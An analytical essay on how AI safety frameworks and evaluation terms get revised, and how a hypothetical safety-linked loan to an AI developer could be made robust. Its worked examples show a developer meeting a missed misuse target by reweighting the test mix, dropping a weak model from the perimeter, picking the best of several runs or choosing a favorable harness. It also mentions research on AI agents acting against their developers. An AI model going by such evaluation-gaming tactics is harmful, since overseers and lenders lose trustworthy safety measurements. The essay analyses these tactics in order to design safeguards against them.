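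Google DeepMind's next revision, in September 2025, was stricter in one respect. The company had already been reviewing safety cases (structured arguments that the risks are acceptable) before releasing models to the public. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, on the grounds that such use can also be dangerous. A loan whose targets covered only released models would miss this risk.

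### Revisions that tightened a requirement

In Version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers, along with regular briefings. Management previously had more control over who checked its work. The changelog gives no reason for the change, although Anthropic explains at some length most of the revisions that loosen its commitments.

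A single revision can also tighten one rule and loosen another. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a public risk report, which the company says it was already doing. It also requires Anthropic to share the fully unredacted version with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. NPR puts the workforce at 5,300, so fewer than 4% of employees might see everything. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and its own rapid growth. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if a redaction hides something important, and the policy relies on employees to raise that concern.

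Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap handles changes to goals more carefully. It lists dated safety goals, which the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company cannot meet it. This promise to try is the closest Anthropic comes to the equal-ambition rule in the better bonds.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and deadline of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would do at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026 and removed the goal from the Roadmap two weeks later. Anyone can check that it did not rewrite the goal first. Lenders could ask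 for the same kind of archive at almost no cost.

Some new restrictions are designed to be temporary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei called this an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise.

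### A negotiated change

The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI are closer to those of a loan, because each side needed the other's agreement to change them. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had a license to use its technology. The license originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, so the board alone could have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by declaring AGI achieved.

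In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel's verdict would still affect other terms, such as how long OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft.

The companies used both of the main ways to deal with a disputed trigger by taking the decision away from the party that stood to gain and reducing how much depended on it. Microsoft had the money and the motive to insist on this, whereas the public has no comparable bargaining power over a safety framework. The negotiation protected Microsoft's commercial interests, and requiring both companies' consent would not have stopped them from weakening a safety term that neither valued.

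### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer doesn't need approval for the change, and the new framework can be less strict than the old one. A company that expected to break a commitment could therefore change it first and explain why a few weeks later.

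The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must record how and why they changed their frameworks, and give the European Commission's AI Office access to the updated version within five business days. The public may get only a summary.

These duties may not apply to a developer's best-known safety document. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A lender relying on the law to learn of changes would need to check which document the law covers, and would do better to require notice of changes to both.

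### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could serve as the verifier does in a sustainability-linked loan, but only if they can publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an evaluation's terms can limit publication. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

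Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Helping other developers go faster is a real safety concern, but withholding those details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so readers cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction.

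Redactions are not always so extensive. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report dealt with the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of a company's research, which is a more commercially sensitive subject.

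The newest agreements give some evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

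Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it when the result has a deadline. If an evaluator found in November that a developer had missed a year-end target, a three-month delay would keep the finding from outsiders until after the deadline. METR's right to disclose redactions would help less here, because the report containing that disclosure would not be out yet. An evaluator could also keep the right to announce, on a fixed date, that it had finished its work and that the developer had asked it to delay publication.

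## How a safety-linked loan to an AI developer could be rewritten

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have disclosed a loan or bond whose price depends on the results of safety tests. The nearest equivalents are ordinary loans, priced only on the risk of default, and proposals for a different kind of bond. Any account of how a safety-linked loan might be rewritten therefore relies on analogy with sustainability-linked debt.

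### The nearest equivalents

The closest proposal, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), concerns catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that pays for the damage if a defined AI disaster occurs. If none occurs, they get it back at maturity, and in the meantime the developer pays them a high coupon. The coupon would include a surcharge that rises or falls with an independent index of the developer's safety practices. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, which gives:

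annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money invested

Suppose a better index score lowered the multiple from 6 to 4. On a $100 million bond, the developer would save $4 million a year, which is 80 times what a typical 0.05-point margin adjustment would save on a loan of the same size. The developer would also have far more reason to influence how the index is calculated. Under the proposal, the index's methods would mature after the first small bonds, but there are no rules for the surcharge when those methods change.

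*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) makes a similar proposal, in which investors demand a higher yield if they expect a developer's system to be harmful or unpredictable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, cautions that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standard setting, underwriting and auditing. A loan cannot replace them either, because an interest rate tied to a safety score is useful only if the score is reliable.

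AI developers already have large loans to which lenders could add safety terms. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) describes a $15 billion revolving credit facility with a margin of 0.75 percentage points at an A credit rating and 1.25 points at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the whole amount, it would pay $75 million a year more at BBB- than at A. A safety adjustment of 0.05 points would change its annual interest by $7.5 million.

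Lenders have also started to negotiate over AI in loans to other companies. The National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) suggests covenants that require borrowers to maintain reasonable AI governance, though it doesn't expect a uniform market standard soon. The Legal 500's *Acts Of God, Acts Of AI* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on H.I.G. Capital's €470 million financing for its purchase of Terras Group, a German engineering company. H.I.G. reportedly won the right to adjust earnings calculations for the effects of AI disruption, which works like the exclusion clauses in some sustainability-linked bonds. Lenders rejected similar wording in Bain Capital's financing of Everllence. Those lenders were protecting their own repayment, and might resist less if the adjustment affected only a safety discount.

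### From emissions to test results

The main terms of a sustainability-linked loan have fairly clear equivalents in AI safety.

| Term | Cement maker | AI developer | A change that could help the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Companies and plants | Models and their uses, including internal ones | Leaving out a weak model |
| Method | Fuel records and emission factors | The set of tests and the test setup | Adding tests on which the new model has improved most |
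| Baseline | Emissions in 2024 | An earlier model's score | Testing the earlier model without all its safeguards |
| Target | A 30% cut by 2030 | Half as many successful misuse attempts | Accepting a smaller cut or a later date |

During a test, a model runs inside other software, called a harness, which controls the tools it can use and what it remembers between steps (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Changing the harness can change the score a great deal, even if the model and the test stay the same.

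ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how a test's setup affects scores, though it measures capability, not safety. It puts models in unfamiliar puzzle environments without stating the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to the company's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and 62.7% respectively, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

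The newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the earlier one on the standard harness, but only 0.1 points higher on the adapted one, because there was almost no room left to improve. Comparing the earlier model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would show a gain of 37.3 points, most of it due to the harness. A loan that specified the test but not the harness would let the borrower choose among these comparisons.

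For many safety tests, the developer would prefer the weaker setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two settings raised another OpenAI model's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, mainly by letting it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. If the test had measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, 7.8% would have looked reassuring, but a customer using the better settings could have got much more out of it. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a provider's customers but rules out software built for the benchmark. A safety-linked loan should go further and require testing with the most effective settings any customer can use, since an attacker could use them too.

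An AI developer that has kept an old model can run it on new tests and restate the baseline directly, which a cement maker can't do because nobody can go back and measure a kiln's 2024 emissions. The developer would also have to keep the model's filters and instructions, because testing the old model without them would make it look worse than it was and exaggerate the improvement. The loan could require the developer to archive the whole system and let the verifier run it.

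### How a miss becomes a pass

Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion and promises to halve the share of misuse attempts in which testers get prohibited help from its model, such as a working cyberattack. Meeting the target lowers the interest margin by 0.05 percentage points, or $500,000 a year, and missing it raises the margin by the same amount.

The original test set has 1,000 attempts. In 750 of them the tester sends a single message, and in the other 250 the tester leads up to the harmful request over a long conversation. The developer later replaces this set with one that has 500 attempts of each kind.

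| Success rate of misuse attempts | Old model | New model | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Long conversations | 20% | 8% | 60% |
| Original tests (750 single, 250 long) | 8% | 5% | 37.5% |
| Replacement tests (500 single, 500 long) | 12% | 6% | 50% |

The developer misses its target on the original tests and meets it exactly on the replacements. It has reported every figure truthfully and restated the baseline correctly, and neither model behaves any differently on the new tests. Only the mix has changed. If *q* is the share of long conversations in the test set, then:

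old model's rate = 4% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*

new model's rate = 4% × (1 − *q*) + 8% × *q*

cut = 12*q* / (4 + 16*q*)

The cut reaches 50% when *q* is one-half, so the developer passes on any test set in which at least half the conversations are long. The better emission factor for coal helped the cement maker in the same way.

The developer might have a good reason to change the tests. If attackers had moved from single messages to long conversations, the new tests would measure the current risk better than the old ones. But the developer would also know where its model had improved before it proposed the new mix, so it could choose tests that favored it. To judge the proposal, the lenders would need evidence of how people actually misuse the model, and most of that evidence is in the developer's own records.

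The replacement tests also look stricter, because more attempts succeed against both models. A developer could truthfully announce that it had adopted harder tests without disclosing that the change made its target easier to meet.

The developer could also exploit chance variation in test results. Suppose the new model's true success rate on the original tests is 5%, so that 50 successes are expected in 1,000 attempts, and the target allows 40. If the attempts are independent, the model has about an 8% chance of passing anyway. If the developer ran ten fresh samples of 1,000 attempts and reported only the best, its chance of a pass would be better than even. The contract should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count every run.

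### Leaving out one model

Perimeter changes can have a similar effect. Suppose the 8% baseline and the 5% result are each averages across two models, weighted by customer use. The main model handles 80% of use and a cheaper one handles 20%.

| | Baseline | Latest result | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 7.5% | 4% | 47% |
| Cheaper model | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Both, weighted by use | 8% | 5% | 37.5% |
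| Cheaper model left out of the latest result only | 8% | 4% | 50% |

Leaving the cheaper model out of the latest result lets the developer meet the target it had missed. Removing that model's predecessor from the baseline as well gives a cut of 47%, which narrowly misses the target. Restating the baseline correctly again leaves the developer with some benefit, because the excluded model had improved least.

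Whether the exclusion is fair depends on what happens to the model. If the developer withdraws it from use, misuse really falls, as emissions do when a company closes a plant. If the developer transfers the model to another company that keeps offering it, or publishes it for anyone to run, the misuse continues outside the perimeter, much as emissions continue when a company sells a plant that stays open.

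Internal models are harder to cover. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own researchers until after the test date, and a perimeter of released models would exclude it. Including internal models in a usage-weighted average would help little, because a model with a few hundred users inside the company would barely affect the average, however dangerous it was. The loan could instead require every model in use to stay within a maximum rate. A good model could then no longer offset a bad one, but the price of the whole loan could depend on a single experimental system.

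### Protections and what they cost

Reporting the old and new measures side by side would be the most cost-effective change. Lenders would see both the 37.5% and the 50%, and could ask why they differed. The contract would also need to state which result sets the margin. A simple rule would be to use the old measure for the next test and the new one after that. Testing a model twice is cheap by the standards of corporate lending. ARC Prize's two sets of GPT-6 Astra results cost about $26,000 and $19,000, though tests that need skilled people to attack the model would cost more.

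The old measure may become misleading, however. Suppose half the original tests have leaked into the new model's training data, so that it refuses all of them, but 8% of fresh attempts still succeed. The measured rate would be 4%, and the developer would pass with a 50% cut although the model was no safer against new attempts. A test can also become too easy once developers have fixed the specific weaknesses it covers. The verifier could check for both problems by writing new attempts of the same kinds, in the same proportions, and comparing the results. A large gap would be a good reason to retire the old tests.

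Requiring a verifier's approval would help with changes that lenders lack the skill to judge. The verifier should run both models on both test sets and explain any difference in the cut, because confirming that the new tests are reasonable would not reveal the problem in the example. But the developer would normally choose and pay the verifier, and few firms are qualified. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, and that auditors should not sell advice to the companies they assess. Rotation would make each auditor less dependent on a developer's goodwill, but each new auditor would need time and access to learn how the developer's systems work.

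The loan could require every lender to approve a change that loosens the target, but only a majority to approve one that tightens it. The developer would have to agree in both cases, because otherwise lenders could raise the target just to collect the premium. The loan would also need to define loosening, since the replacement tests look harder but make the target easier to meet. The parties could apply the terms from before and after the change to the latest results, and treat any change that increases the measured cut as loosening.

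The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability linked loans*, a model clause from a group that drafts climate-related contract terms, is less strict. It lets the borrower change its sustainability strategy with the consent of the sustainability coordinator, who acts on the Majority Lenders' instructions and cannot unreasonably refuse or delay consent. Even this clause, if applied to an AI developer's safety framework, would give lenders a say they don't have today.

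Requiring unanimous approval makes holdouts more likely, and frequent updates would increase the risk. In the earlier example, ten banks had a 74% chance of all approving one change in time. If a five-year loan needed new tests every six months, the chance that all ten updates would pass on time would be about 5%. Lenders could reduce the number of votes by letting the verifier replace leaked or outdated tests with new ones of the same kinds and in the same proportions. They would then vote only on changes to the mix, the setup or the perimeter.

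A freeze on changes to the measure before each test date would stop a developer from changing it after seeing that it was going to miss the target. Six months might be enough for a cement maker, but an AI developer can test its own model at any time, so it may know the likely result much earlier. A better rule would fix the tests before the model finishes training. The drawback is that the tests would not cover any new method of attack that appeared during the freeze. The developer should remain free to improve its safeguards in that period, and lenders could ask for results on the new attack that would not affect the margin.

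METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, has a much shorter waiting period. A committee approves each update at least two weeks before the company adopts it, and the company publishes the update when it adopts it. Two weeks gives the committee time to reconsider but would do little to stop a change made with a test result in mind.

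Publishing changes would let outsiders judge them, which matters because lenders may be happy with an easier target. But publishing the misuse tests in full would give attackers a list of things to try, and other developers could train on the tests, by accident or on purpose. The developer could instead publish the kinds of attack, their proportions, the number of attempts, the setup and the results on both versions, and show the attempts only to the verifier. Readers would then have to trust the verifier to judge whether the tests were any good.

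Even lenders may struggle to get that much. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reported that some lenders offered part of a $4.6 billion debt deal did not get a detailed look at the company's finances, and that some declined to take part as a result. Such disclosures are standard in lending. A developer in a strong enough position to withhold its accounts would probably be at least as reluctant to share security tests. Lenders' main protection is to refuse to lend, as some did in this case.

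Keeping the highest margin if talks fail would remove the developer's reason to stall but, as with emissions, would let lenders profit from rejecting a fair change. The contract could send the premium to an independent safety research fund, so that neither side would gain if talks failed. Lenders would give up very little, since the $500,000 premium in the example, shared among ten banks, is $50,000 each.

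A harsher penalty may also lead to weaker targets. The Chancery Lane Project notes that making a breach an event of default could discourage borrowers from accepting ambitious targets, and offers a higher margin or declassification as alternatives. A developer facing a permanent premium if talks failed might insist on a target it was sure to meet. Lenders would have to compare the original target with the developer's recent rate of improvement before signing, when they had the most bargaining power.

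### Where emissions are a poor guide

A cement maker and its banks can take their rules for restating a baseline from the GHG Protocol. AI safety testing has no settled rules for when to restate an earlier model's score, how large a change has to be to require it, or how to choose the new tests. The parties to a safety-linked loan would have to write these rules themselves, and each loan might define a successful misuse attempt differently.

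A lender could not rely on developers' own frameworks for the loan's targets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A lender cannot tie the loan's margin to a commitment that has no number, and a number chosen only for the loan would have no track record.

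Insurers might eventually supply better rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to mutuals, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, and gives the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited in the nuclear power industry. Members of a mutual share the cost of one another's accidents, so they have much more reason than banks with a few basis points at stake to insist on honest tests. But a mutual of AI developers would consist of direct competitors, who might agree on a standard that suited all of them.

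AI measures also become outdated much faster than emissions data. The LMA asks borrowers to base their targets on at least three years of results where feasible. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on it by November. The blogger Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described both tests as saturated. These are capability tests, but a safety test would have the same problem once the measured rate of misuse reached zero. The test could not show further improvement, and keeping the target meaningful would require changing the test.

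Attackers adapt to safeguards, a problem with no parallel in measuring emissions. A developer might halve the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on its model while people found new ones that worked more often. The number of successful attacks can also rise while the success rate falls, just as a cement maker's total emissions can rise while its emissions per tonne fall. If attempts grew from one million to two million a year and the success rate fell from 8% to 5%, successful attacks would still rise from 80,000 to 100,000.

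Each successful misuse attempt may also do far more harm as models become more capable, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a new kiln or an old one. An unchanged misuse target could therefore permit more harm every year. Lenders could weight each kind of misuse by its likely severity, but that would give the developer another part of the method to renegotiate.

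These differences make one set of tests a poor fit for a loan of five years or more. The parties could instead agree on tests and targets one year at a time. The loan contract would state that if they failed to agree on the next set, the previous target would remain in force and the developer would lose any discount. Lenders could still accept weak targets each year, but the developer could not gain by letting the talks end without agreement.
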